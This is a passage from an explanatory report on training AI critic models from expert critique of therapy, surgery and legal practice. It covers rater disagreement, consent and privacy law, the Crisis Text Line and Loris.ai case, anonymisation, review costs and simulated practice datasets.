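| Keeping the schools apart | Two supervisors from each of three schools | 6,000 | Differences in values |
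| Training on distributions | Ten raters | 10,000 | Questions on which the profession is divided |

Averaging can also correct for differences in strictness. Cheng and Farmer estimated each judge's generosity and removed it from the scores, which is fairer than dropping the highest and lowest scores. This works only if each judge scores several students and each student is scored by several judges. It doesn't help when an expert gives nearly everyone a 2, because subtracting that expert's average leaves almost no difference between students. It also doesn't work for written critiques.

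Adjudication takes little work because it concentrates on the disputed cases. Jafari and colleagues oppose it, arguing that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible philosophy and that long discussion can produce conformity. Their objection is convincing when experts disagree about values, but not when a supervisor missed a sentence. Storing each expert's view from before the discussion would show which had happened.

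**Weighting** gives more reliable experts more influence. If experts err independently on yes-or-no questions and a fraction a of an expert's answers are right, the best weight for that expert is log[a / (1 − a)]. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% expert outvotes two 70% experts combined. When the right answers aren't known, programs usually estimate a from how often an expert agrees with the others, which makes experts from a minority school look inaccurate. It is safer to estimate a from planted faults and from facts that can be checked in the case file. Ling and colleagues asked the finance professionals whether each question was relevant to their own job, which is a simpler basis for weighting.

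One option is to keep the schools of thought apart by storing each critique with its author's approach, which Jafari and colleagues suggest asking about before the work begins. A critic model that has labels such as "safety first" or "engagement first" in its context can then learn to write each kind of critique. Someone still has to choose which kind to use. A crisis line might reasonably choose safety, but the choice is harder for a general chatbot, whose next user may be in danger or only curious.

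**Training on distributions** teaches a model how experts divide. If 7 of 10 supervisors call a reply faulty, the target is 0.7 instead of a plain "yes", and training reduces

L = −[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)],

where p is the model's probability that the reply is faulty. The loss is lowest at p = 0.7. Two raters are too few for this. If only 20% of physicians would object to a reply, two chosen at random would still split 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and 94.1% of HealthBench cases had exactly two.

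Even when a model accurately predicts that experts will disagree, developers still have to decide what to do about it. A developer might accept the majority view on a reply about sleep habits, but if the reply is to someone who may be suicidal, it could be sensible to act when even a fifth of experts would object. Jafari and colleagues recommend that strong disagreement trigger more cautious behaviour or review by a person. Averaging the ratings makes this impossible, because a reply that every expert rates 3 gets the same score as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5.

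## Who must consent, and can the recordings be kept private?

A client who lets a supervisor hear a session hasn't agreed to let a company train a model on it. The counsellor, the supervisor and the people the client talks about also have something at stake, and developers can't realistically ask all of them. US health privacy law allows a clinic to share session material for AI training without the client's consent, provided it first removes anything that could identify the client. This is difficult in therapy, because the identifying details are often the ones the supervisor commented on.

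### Whose interests does a recording involve?

For the session about the unopened post, and for a recorded operation, the list is longer than it first appears:

| Who | What is at stake | Can a developer ask them? |
|---|---|---|
| Client or patient | Grief, fears or a medical condition, in the person's own words or body | Yes |
| Counsellor or surgeon | A recorded mistake and an expert's explanation of it | Yes, but a trainee may find it hard to refuse |
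| Others present | Nurses' and anaesthetists' conversation during an operation | Yes, if someone tells them beforehand |
| People the client talks about | A dead mother's debts, a brother's drinking | Rarely |
| Supervisor or reviewer | Judgements that an employer or a court might question | Yes |
| Clinic or hospital | Its duty of confidentiality and its legal liability | Yes |

Hall and Schulman call digital medical information an "anticommons", a resource with many rightsholders, any of whom can block its use. Vittetoe and Langerman's *Annotated Bibliography on the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Surgical Recording* summarises their paper and one on eye surgery that proposes that the institution owns the medical record and the patient owns the information in it. On that view, neither the clinic nor the trainee could sell a recorded session without others' agreement.

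AI companies have nonetheless asked individual workers for material that involves other people. In 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI and the training-data firm Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors also had to supply the original request behind each piece of work, and OpenAI gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove private data. Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see a risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. The reports concern office documents, but a trainee who uploaded recorded sessions under such a scheme would be deciding for everyone else in the recordings.

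### Why consent to supervision isn't enough

Supervision may improve the client's own treatment, and usually the recording is seen by a few people who owe the client confidentiality. A training dataset mainly benefits a company and its future users, and it can circulate for years among people the client has never heard of.

Brennan and Kirby (2023) write in *Intraoperative video recording in otolaryngology for surgical education* that before a recorded operation, the patient should understand why it will be recorded, who will see the recording, where and for how long the hospital will keep it, and how staff will protect the patient's identity. The patient should also be able to withdraw consent, and the hospital needs a way to delete the footage. A form that mentions only "training" fails this standard if the patient takes it to mean training doctors.

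Even patients who agree to be recorded may not be making an informed or free choice. Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider, uses an AI tool called Abridge to record appointments, including therapy sessions, and draft the notes. *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (The Markup, 2026) reports that clinicians must ask patients first, but several clinicians said the consent process doesn't cover where the recordings go, how long they are kept or who has access. Kaiser hadn't given them this information when they asked. One of them, who represents colleagues in workplace investigations, said managers often recommend the tool to staff who have fallen behind on paperwork. Clinicians who need the tool to catch up aren't well placed to tell patients that refusing is fine.

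The therapy company Talkspace has already used its archive to build a product, a conversational AI guide called Tee, which it launched in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* reports that Tee draws on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that users had consented to share the anonymised data. According to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, users accept a privacy policy that lets the company use their text, audio and video messages to "develop new products". Americans can ask Talkspace to delete their data but, unlike users in the European Union, have no right under the policy to opt out of particular uses. In 2022, the company's chief legal officer told US senators that treatment data was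 "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". Someone who signed up then could reasonably be surprised to learn of Tee.

Some writers think patients need only a chance to opt out when a hospital records an operation to improve its own quality. Van Dalen and colleagues, in a paper that Vittetoe and Langerman summarise, argue that the patient isn't the object of such a study, so removing identifiers is enough. Their argument is plausible for a video of a surgeon's stitching, but much weaker for therapy, where the client's words make up half the record and the critique is partly about those words.

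Outside review is also inconsistent. Ethics boards oversee research, but a medical ethicist quoted in Relias Media's *Many Ethical Considerations if Surgeons Record Procedures* notes that oversight of educational recordings and quality projects varies between hospitals. *Intraoperative Video Recording* (Huang, Ryoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 studies of recorded operations with learners present and found that 73.8% reported their status with an ethics board. The studies also varied in whether researchers obtained consent from patients and participants. A developer who acquires these recordings may be unable to find out what the people involved agreed to.

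### What US health privacy law allows

The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The *Definitions* section of its regulations, published online in the eCFR, counts supervised training programmes for students and practitioners as "health care operations", for which a clinic generally doesn't need the patient's separate authorisation. An AI company's model is neither a student nor a practitioner, so this provision gives the company no obvious right to the recordings.

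However, the same definition includes creating de-identified health information. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives a clinic two ways to do this:

- **Safe harbour.** The clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, dates other than the year, voice prints and full-face images. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from the rest.
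- **Expert determination.** A qualified expert finds that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify the patient, and documents the analysis.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule, and its *Workshop on the HIPAA Privacy Rule's De-Identification Standard* explains that after either step, the clinic may use or share the information "for any purpose without restriction", although other laws may apply. HIPAA therefore doesn't require anyone to tell the man in the example that a company is training a model on his session.

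A clinic can also share a *limited data set*, which leaves out names, voice prints and faces but may keep dates and towns. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in it, and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A published comparison of critic models would probably qualify as research, but building a commercial product might not.

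HIPAA gives extra protection to *psychotherapy notes*, which a mental health professional makes about the content of a counselling session and keeps separate from the medical record. Section 164.508, in eCFR's *Security and Privacy*, requires the patient's authorisation for most uses of these notes but makes an exception for the provider's own supervised training programmes.

It is uncertain whether a session recording counts as such a note. In commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS explained that it meant a therapist's personal notes, and that notes "routinely shared with others" don't qualify. A tape that a trainee makes to play to a supervisor probably doesn't qualify, then, and neither does a critique that the supervisor writes for the trainee. However, the definition includes notes "in any medium", which might cover a tape, and the exception for supervised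 training suggests that some use in supervision is compatible with the special status. A clinic would therefore need legal advice about its own recordings, and it would be unwise to assume that the strongest protection in the law applies to them.

Many therapy apps fall outside HIPAA, which covers only health plans, claims clearinghouses and providers that bill in certain ways. Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, a guide published by an app maker, points to two other rules. One is the Federal Trade Commission's rule on health data breaches, whose current version has applied to health apps since July 2024, and the other is a Utah law on data from mental health chatbots. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and a California legislator proposed a similar measure in January 2026. The Illinois law also requires therapists who use AI to assist with a recorded or transcribed session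 to tell the client in writing what the AI is used for and obtain consent. These laws mainly concern AI systems that treat or talk to clients, so they may not cover a company that trains a critic model on old supervision tapes and never offers therapy.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter by default. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, lists seven principles. The most important here is *purpose limitation*, which bars an organisation that collected data for one purpose from reusing it for an incompatible one. The regulation treats scientific research with suitable safeguards as compatible, but product development doesn't become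 research just because a developer labels it that way.

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but replacing a client's name with a code doesn't make the data anonymous if someone can still reasonably link the code to the client, for example with a list that the clinic keeps. The same is true of codes for reviewers. "Supervisor 07" lets a developer compare one supervisor's comments without knowing who the supervisor is, but the code is still personal data for a clinic that holds the list.

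### Removing identities from transcripts, voices and video

Names are easier to remove from a transcript than other identifying details, but even small error rates add up. Suppose a program finds 99% of names and each session contains 20. If its misses are independent, it has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of removing all 20, so about 18 of every 100 transcripts would still contain at least one name.

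A life story is harder to remove because no single word gives it away. Imagine a town with 40,000 adults, of whom 1% have lost their mother in the past year and one in 200 drives a bus. If the two facts are unrelated, about two people fit both:

40,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 2.

One more detail, such as a brother abroad, could identify the client. A stranger who doesn't know the town might still not work out who it is, but a colleague or an ex-wife would already know that detail. The safe harbour rule partly covers this by including any other unique identifying characteristic among the identifiers to be removed, but the clinic must still notice which combinations of details are unique.

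Changing the details can also spoil the critique. The editor could turn the bus driver into a postman without much loss if the letters didn't matter, but here they do. If the editor removed the mother's funeral, the supervisor would still object to the reassurance, but readers couldn't tell what the client feared. The editor also has to make the same changes in the critique and the correction, since both may repeat what the client said.

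A voice can identify someone even if the words don't. Deleting the audio after transcription avoids this but loses the pauses and tone that a supervisor may be commenting on. Disguising the voice keeps the pauses but may distort the tone. In the operating theatre, a microphone can also pick up staff talking about the patient. Brennan and Kirby suggest recording without sound and adding spoken commentary afterwards, and they cite a survey in which 63.8% of gynaecologists, urologists and residents preferred video alone. This method works for later coaching, but it could not have captured the trainers' live comments collected in *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback*.

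Blurring faces involves the same trade-off in therapy, because it hides the client's reaction to what the counsellor said. Keyhole surgery is much easier to anonymise, since the camera films the inside of the body. Of the studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 54.6% used this kind of view and 65.0% used video without sound. But if the camera is still running when a surgeon takes it out to clean the lens, it can film the staff or the patient's face. An editor has to cut that footage and remove any name or date on the screen.

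The evidence that such editing works is weaker than it appears. Silas, Grassia and Langerman, in a study that Vittetoe and Langerman list, concluded that edited operating-room video can keep the surgical detail and still seem anonymous to viewers. But a video can seem anonymous even when someone who tried could identify the people in it. A better test would give people who know the clinic a sample of edited records and count how many clients and staff they can name.

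### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. Its agreement with the company Loris.ai became a scandal in 2022, although the charity had removed names and its terms of service allowed the sharing. One of its board members, the technology researcher danah boyd, published an unusually detailed account of the decisions that led there. As described by boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, the charity found more and more uses for the conversations:

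1. It stored them so that another counsellor could take over hours or days later.
2. Supervisors reviewed them to help counsellors at the time and to give feedback afterwards.
3. The charity drew on them to improve the training of new counsellors.
4. It analysed incoming messages to decide who needed help most urgently.
5. It gave outside researchers restricted access to scrubbed conversations, under contracts that prohibited re-identification.
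6. It made a similar agreement with Loris.ai, a for-profit company started by the charity's founder.

An archive of supervised therapy could easily follow the same path. In boyd's view, it was ethical to use conversations to train counsellors without explicit consent, and would have been unethical not to, because the training helped the next person in crisis. The same argument then supported research, and later Loris, which planned to teach more people to handle difficult conversations. The board had refused to sell data outright, but it hoped its stake in Loris would one day help fund the service.

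Loris ended up making customer service software. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns*, it used anonymised conversations to create and market the software, had promised the charity a share of its profits, and had the same chief executive as the charity for more than a year. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports Politico's finding that people had to agree to the data sharing with Loris before they could speak to a counsellor. The charity pointed them to its terms when they first made contact, but boyd knew that nobody in a crisis would read them.

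Politico published its investigation on Friday, 28 January 2022. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked both organisations to stop sharing and monetising the data, according to *Crisis Text Line ends controversial relationship with for-profit AI company* (2022). The charity ended the agreement the following Monday, and by then boyd regretted voting for it.

The strongest criticism came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had once called the charity a "model steward of personal data" after a discussion about academic research that didn't mention Loris. EPIC (2022) argued that no scrubbing technique or terms of service could make commercial use of these messages ethical. It also pointed out that the charity's website had ruled out commercial use in 2016, saying "Never ever ever". Better anonymisation would address the fear of exposure,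 but a developer who wants to use therapy recordings also has to answer the complaint that a company is profiting from people's worst moments.

The charity's chief executive later gave a more favourable account in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (Trujillo, 2025), writing that the charity gained nothing financially, that Loris accessed no data after early 2020, and that the charity required Loris to return or delete the data it had. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) described this only as a request. Neither account mentions what happened to any models or software Loris had already built with the data. Texters must still accept a privacy policy to use the service, but the policy now begins with a plain summary, and they can text DELETE to have their conversations removed.

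### The practitioner's risk

HIPAA's list of identifiers covers the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, so it does little to protect the person whose mistake a critique records. A recording stripped of all the client's identifiers could still contain the counsellor's name and voice. Hospitals therefore need separate consent from the surgeon and the trainee, as Brennan and Kirby recommend, including an explanation of how the recording might affect assessments and careers.

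European law gives practitioners more control. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a supervisor's critique is the trainee's personal data, even if the client is anonymous.

Employers may also be tempted to use recordings for discipline. One paper on Vittetoe and Langerman's list supports filming operations to catch inappropriate staff behaviour, and compares the cameras to speed cameras. That may be a good use of video, but it is hard to combine with coaching. If trainees expect a critique to reach the person who decides whether they pass, they have even more reason to submit only their safest sessions.

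Recordings can also become evidence in court. In the case Proof News investigated, a nurse practitioner used Talkspace after losing her job and later sued her former employer for discrimination. The employer's lawyers obtained a court order for her records and produced a transcript of what she had typed to her therapist, which contained far more than a therapist's brief notes would have.

In a malpractice suit, a court might see the video of an operation while the reviewers' comments stay confidential. Most US states keep hospital peer review proceedings out of such suits so that doctors can criticise each other frankly. The details vary, but the protection usually covers the reviewers' analysis and not the original medical record. It is disputed when a recording becomes part of that record, according to a review that Vittetoe and Langerman summarise. Comments written for an AI dataset may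 not count as peer review at all, and a hospital that gives protected comments to an outside company could weaken its claim to keep them secret. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psychotherapy notes provision* (2002) warns that the rule for psychotherapy notes doesn't protect them in a malpractice suit brought by the patient.

Outcome bias can make a critique harsher, and a harsher critique would be especially useful to a plaintiff. Having reviewers comment before they learn the outcome therefore also protects the practitioner.

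### Moots of real cases

A student moot on an invented problem contains little confidential information. The organisers mainly need consent from the students and judges, although a US law school may also have to treat its recordings as protected student records.

Lawyers who rehearse a real case face a much greater risk. The recording contains their strategy, and the critique identifies the weakest points in their argument, which the other side would most like to know. Under US law, a confidential conversation between lawyer and client usually loses its privilege if it is shared with an outsider. Material prepared for a lawsuit is somewhat better protected, and mainly loses that protection if a lawyer discloses it to the opponent or makes it much easier for the opponent to obtain. It is unclear how a court would treat a recording given to an AI developer under a confidentiality agreement.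 The cautious course is to wait until the case and any appeals are over and then ask for the client's consent, because a lawyer's duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends.

### Comparing the remedies

Clinics and developers can combine several protections:

| Remedy | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered consent | People choose between supervision, research, training within the clinic and commercial training | People whom the client talks about still have no say |
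| A waiting period before training | Anyone who changes their mind can withdraw completely | Later withdrawals |
| Secure access | Reviewers and developers work on the clinic's computers and can't download recordings | Misuse by people with access, and later changes of purpose |
| Local training | The recordings stay in the clinic and only the trained model or its updates leave | The model may have memorised passages |
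| Simulated sessions | No real client is involved | Realism |

Tiered consent is probably the best place to start because it corrects the main fault in the Crisis Text Line case, where one acceptance covered everything. The clinic should ask after the session, when the client knows what he said, and someone other than his counsellor should ask, so that he doesn't fear that refusing will affect his treatment. But clients who have just told a counsellor something shameful are likely to refuse more often, so the archive would contain fewer of the conversations in which a counsellor's mistake does the most harm.

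Local training needs a further safeguard against memorisation. *Differential privacy* adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person can affect the result. In its simplest form, for every possible set of results,

P(result with the client's data) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including the client can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. For critique data, the guarantee has to cover everything from one client, since a single session may produce 20 comments and a guarantee for each comment separately would be much weaker. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be worse for small collections, which most archives of expert critique are.

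### Withdrawal after training

Before training, a clinic can honour a withdrawal of consent by deleting the recording, the transcript, the critiques and every copy. After training, deletion still prevents new uses and leaks, but it doesn't change the model. Hashimoto and colleagues list this among the problems that may require new privacy laws. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, so a person who withdraws after training may have no right to have the model retrained. That depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that regulators have to decide this case by case.

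The reliable way to remove someone's influence is to retrain the model without their data. A developer can reduce the retraining by planning for withdrawals. If the developer trains 20 small models, each on data from a different twentieth of the clients, and combines their outputs by vote, a withdrawal means retraining only one of them. But each model has so little training data that all 20 may be inaccurate. Methods that adjust a finished model to remove someone's influence are quicker, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of it.

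Oversight data complicates withdrawal because its influence can pass from one model to another. Suppose a developer trains a critic on the session about the unopened post, then uses the critic's judgements to train a counselling model. If the client later withdraws, retraining the critic without the session doesn't change the counselling model. The counselling model is unlikely to reveal anything about the client, since it wasn't trained on the session, but the client may still object to the session being used. A consent form should therefore tell people the date after which withdrawal can no longer undo the training, and that other models may learn from the first one.

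## What does expert critique cost, and can simulated practice replace it?

Reviewing 10,000 recorded acts twice each would cost roughly $30,000 to $400,000 in most professions, depending on who reviews them and how much of each recording they must hear. A large AI company could easily pay that, but many clinics and university groups could not. Simulated practice is cheaper and avoids many of the consent problems, so it appeals even to developers with money. However, simulated clients respond less than real ones to what a counsellor says, and a model told to play a bad counsellor mostly makes the mistakes someone thought to ask for.

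### The price of 10,000 critiques

The experts who commented on *Ego-Exo4D* spent just over 6,000 hours on 117,812 comments, or about three minutes per comment. Ling and colleagues designed their finance survey to take under five minutes per question. They paid $15 for ten questions, or $1.50 per critique.

For hourly rates, Chaszczewicz and colleagues paid $30 to the practitioners who annotated FeedbackESConv and $150 to the senior supervisors they interviewed. The estimates below use these rates and assume that:

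- two reviewers independently judge each of 10,000 acts, which makes 20,000 reviews;
- the developer pays only for time spent reviewing;
- the recordings already exist, and everyone in them has consented.

The cost is then 20,000 × minutes per review ÷ 60 × hourly rate.

| Type of review | Minutes per review | Total hours | At $30 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a short video, as in *Ego-Exo4D* | 3 | 1,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
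| Finance survey, at its time limit | 5 | 1,667 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Comment on a therapy session | 8 | 2,667 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Search for subtle bugs, as for CriticGPT | 50 | 16,667 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |

The therapy figure assumes that each reviewer hears a 50-minute session and comments on ten acts in it, so listening adds five minutes to each three-minute comment. In *Ego-Exo4D*, the experts made about seven comments per minute of video, so even two full viewings add only about 17 seconds per comment. The last row shows that the difficulty of finding the fault can affect the cost more than the reviewer's wage does.

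The $80,000 therapy estimate leaves out the cost of training reviewers, settling their disagreements and anonymising transcripts. Training 20 reviewers for 40 hours each, roughly what coders of motivational interviewing need, takes 800 hours. If the two reviewers disagree as often as the physicians in HealthBench, a third expert has to settle 2,250 cases, which takes another 300 hours at eight minutes each. At $30 an hour, training and settling disagreements add $33,000, which raises the estimate to $113,000 without anonymisation.

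Cheap reviews may also be worse. Chaszczewicz and colleagues tested three experienced practitioners and dropped one whose work the other two rated 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5. The finance professionals' comments cost little, but many were very short.

### Letting a model write the first draft

One way to save experts' time is to have a language model draft the critique and ask an expert to correct it. Chaszczewicz and colleagues tested this before building FeedbackESConv. Each expert annotated ten conversations from scratch and another ten by revising GPT-4's drafts, then rated the other experts' work.

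The raters preferred the revised drafts for 61.1% of the counsellor's replies, preferred the annotations written from scratch for 19.3%, and had no strong preference for the remaining 19.7%. Average quality was also higher with drafts, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.54. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive, because they come from the two experts who remained after the third was dropped.

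The comparison did not include unrevised drafts, so it can't show how much the experts contributed. In an earlier pilot, all three experts rated GPT-4's own annotations of ten conversations 5 out of 5, although some found the language "stuffy" and "medical". When experts revised drafts, they often added a second goal for the reply or made a suggested question more open.

The main risk is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the draft includes a favourable comment on the reassurance in the counselling example, a busy supervisor may leave it in. A critic model trained on the result would then learn to miss the same faults as the drafting model, from critiques that an expert appears to have approved. Anchoring can also inflate agreement, because two supervisors who revise the same draft will tend to keep the same parts. Asking raters which critique they prefer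 doesn't reveal this problem, since a rater may like a fluent critique that misses the most serious fault.

A developer can measure anchoring by deleting correct criticisms from a random sample of drafts. Suppose experts notice a fault 80% of the time when they work alone, but only 50% of the time when they see a draft that omits it. Anchoring then makes them miss the fault in an additional 30% of cases. It is safer to have experts mark the faulty passages before they see the draft and to use the model only to help with the wording.

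That would save less money. In the therapy estimate, listening takes five of the eight minutes, so halving the other three would cut the total by only 19%.

### Mistakes made to order

Xu and colleagues went further and simulated the practice itself. Their dataset, EthicScaff, contains conversations in which a language model plays a novice counsellor who breaks a particular ethical principle. They built it in these steps:

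1. Clinical experts listed 15 common ethical mistakes by novices and added a category for exemplary practice. For each of these 16 patterns, they described the behaviour and how a supervisor should explain it.
2. The researchers took 106 client cases and had a language model play each client, including the client's reaction to the counsellor's mistake.
3. They instructed another simulated speaker, the counsellor, to show one of the 16 patterns throughout the conversation.
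4. They ran every combination of client and pattern six times, which produced 106 × 16 × 6 = 10,176 conversations.
5. A simulated supervisor, told which pattern the counsellor had been given, quoted the faulty sentence and wrote feedback.
6. GPT-4o improved the feedback and checked it against criteria written by two experts. Feedback that kept failing went to two licensed experts for manual revision. After this and other cleaning, 9,915 records remained.

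The researchers know the type of mistake because they requested it, so nobody has to search 10,000 conversations for examples of cultural insensitivity. But the request doesn't specify which sentence will contain the mistake, so a model still has to find it. The simulated counsellor may also leave out the requested mistake or add a different one.

Mistakes are also unrealistically common. Fifteen of the 16 patterns are mistakes, so about 94% of the conversations should contain a serious one. A critic trained on them could learn to expect a mistake in every conversation. In FeedbackESConv, by comparison, experts found no fault in more than half of the replies.

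Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 between automated and manual refinement of the feedback. This doesn't show that two supervisors would independently find the same violation in a conversation. With 9,915 records, a developer could afford to have supervisors judge a random sample without telling them which mistake each one was meant to contain.

### Rewarding explanations that help a weaker model

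Xu and colleagues trained their supervisor model on EthicScaff, then used reinforcement learning to make its explanations more useful. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, tries to find the faulty sentence and name the type of mistake, both before and after reading the supervisor's explanation. The supervisor earns a reward if the weaker model improves, as long as the explanation doesn't give away the answer. The reward is

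R = λ₁ (precision after − precision before) + λ₂ (accuracy after − accuracy before),

where precision is the share of quoted sentences that are actually faulty, accuracy is whether the type of mistake is right, and the λs set the weight of each part. Suppose both weights are 0.5. The weaker model first quotes four sentences, one of them faulty, and names the wrong type. After reading the explanation, it quotes two sentences, one of them faulty, and names the right type. The reward is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.25) + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.625.

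The supervisor also earns rewards for its own correct answers and for following the required format. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the supervisor. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Version | Naming the mistake (F1) | Finding the sentence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 45.7 | 69.5 |
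| Qwen3-8B, asked to reason first | 44.8 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned on EthicScaff | 75.2 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning without the reward for helping | 87.2 | 73.2 |
| Full method | 88.6 | 74.2 |
| Full method, but without GPT-4o's refinement of the data | 59.6 | 46.8 |

The reward for helping the weaker model raises the score for naming the mistake by only 1.4 points and the score for finding the sentence by 1.1. Most of the gain comes from the data and the other rewards. The large drop without refinement is surprising, because GPT-4o refined the written feedback rather than the labels that this test checks. Still, the drop suggests that a developer shouldn't skip quality control just because the conversations are cheap.

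Rewarding a critic for teaching is still an attractive idea, but here the weaker model is given an explanation of one conversation and then tested on the same one. Its parameters don't change, so the explanation has given it a good hint rather than a lasting skill. A better reward would depend on how well the weaker model does with a new client.

The feedback helped a simulated novice counsellor, whose score for working well with the client rose from 4.68 without feedback to 5.05 with feedback from an untrained supervisor model and 6.06 from the trained one. The evidence from people is much weaker. Six graduate students rated their confidence before and after reading feedback, and it rose on all eight skills. There was no comparison group, and the trial by Louie and colleagues showed that confidence is a poor guide to skill.

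### Real trainees with actors

Another option is to keep the human trainee and replace only the client. A *standardised patient* is a person, often an actor, who plays the same patient for many trainees. The mistakes still come from a human trainee, and no real client has to reveal anything private. If an actor costs $30 an hour and each session takes an hour, hiring actors for the 1,000 sessions in the therapy estimate would add $30,000.

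People do not behave quite the same way with actors as with real clients. *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 Swedish cattle vets in both situations. Each vet advised actors playing farm staff in three telephone calls and also recorded consultations with real farmers. Coders who didn't know who was speaking rated the vets' skill. With real farmers, the vets showed less empathy (p = 0.003), worked less in partnership (p < 0.001) and did less to encourage talk of change (p < 0.001).

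The setting may explain some of the difference, because the real consultations took place on farms and the role-plays by telephone. But the vets chose which farmers to record, and that should have made the real consultations look better, if anything. Bard and colleagues also cite research in which clinicians exaggerated their empathy during simulations. Recordings made with actors may therefore contain too few failures of empathy.

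The vets who did best with actors also tended to do best with farmers, so role-play can still help identify who needs training. Other studies found a weaker link. Bard and colleagues cite one in which correlations between performance with actors and with real clients ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, and another in which they averaged 0.4. Even at 0.4, performance in one setting accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

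A language model can play the client more cheaply than an actor. Experts rated the simulated patients in Louie and colleagues' study 6 out of 7 for realism on average. But all three patients had instructions to be reluctant to offer or accept solutions. This made the practice sessions comparable, but a collection built this way would contain little evidence of how trainees handle a client who agrees too quickly.

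### Do simulated clients react to what the counsellor says?

A supervisor can use a transcript to show what a counsellor's reply led to only if the client's reaction depends on that reply. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in ten collections of counselling conversations, some real, some partly real and some entirely simulated.

Write X for the counsellor's strategy, such as asking a question, Y for the client's current distress and Y′ for the client's distress in the next turn. The researchers measured

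I(X; Y′ | Y),

which is how much X tells us about Y′ when we already know Y. If a client calms down on schedule whatever the counsellor says, the value is zero. They made the same calculation for the counsellor's emotion, and corrected both for the stage of the conversation.

They then gave GPT-4o more detailed instructions to see whether it could produce more realistic conversations. The real conversations are from ESConv, the collection that FeedbackESConv was built from.

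| Measure | Real | GPT-4o, original instructions | GPT-4o, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end on a positive emotion | 67.3% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Point at which recovery begins (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Link between counsellor's strategy and client's next state (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Link between counsellor's emotion and client's next state (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

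Detailed instructions made the overall course of the conversation more realistic but improved the client's reactions much less. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none closed even 15% of the gap on either link. Asking for realism can also make simulated clients less realistic. The instructions for PsychEval, an existing collection, called for resistance and changes of subject, and its clients' moods shifted more often than real people's.

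ESConv is an imperfect standard because its helpers were not professional therapists. Another limitation is that a language model labelled the emotions, though three different models agreed fairly well on them (kappa of 0.62 to 0.68). *Feel the Difference?* (2025) similarly found that simulated cognitive behavioural therapy sessions were fluent but differed from real ones in how emotions changed.

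Fluency can also hide clinical mistakes. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) examined simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder gradually face what they fear. It notes that such sessions can include errors that automatic measures and people without clinical training often miss, such as encouraging the patient to avoid a painful memory. Simulated practice therefore still requires experts to catch mistakes that the simulated therapist wasn't instructed to make.

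### What each substitute leaves out

| Substitute | Unforeseen errors | Real consequences | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, expert revises | Present in the recording, but the expert may overlook them if the draft does | Present | As rare as in ordinary practice |
| Simulated counsellor and client | Mostly absent, apart from the simulator's own faults | Absent | Available on demand, as the designer imagines them |
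| Real trainee with an actor | Present, though trainees may be more careful | Absent | Available on demand, with a real trainee's response |

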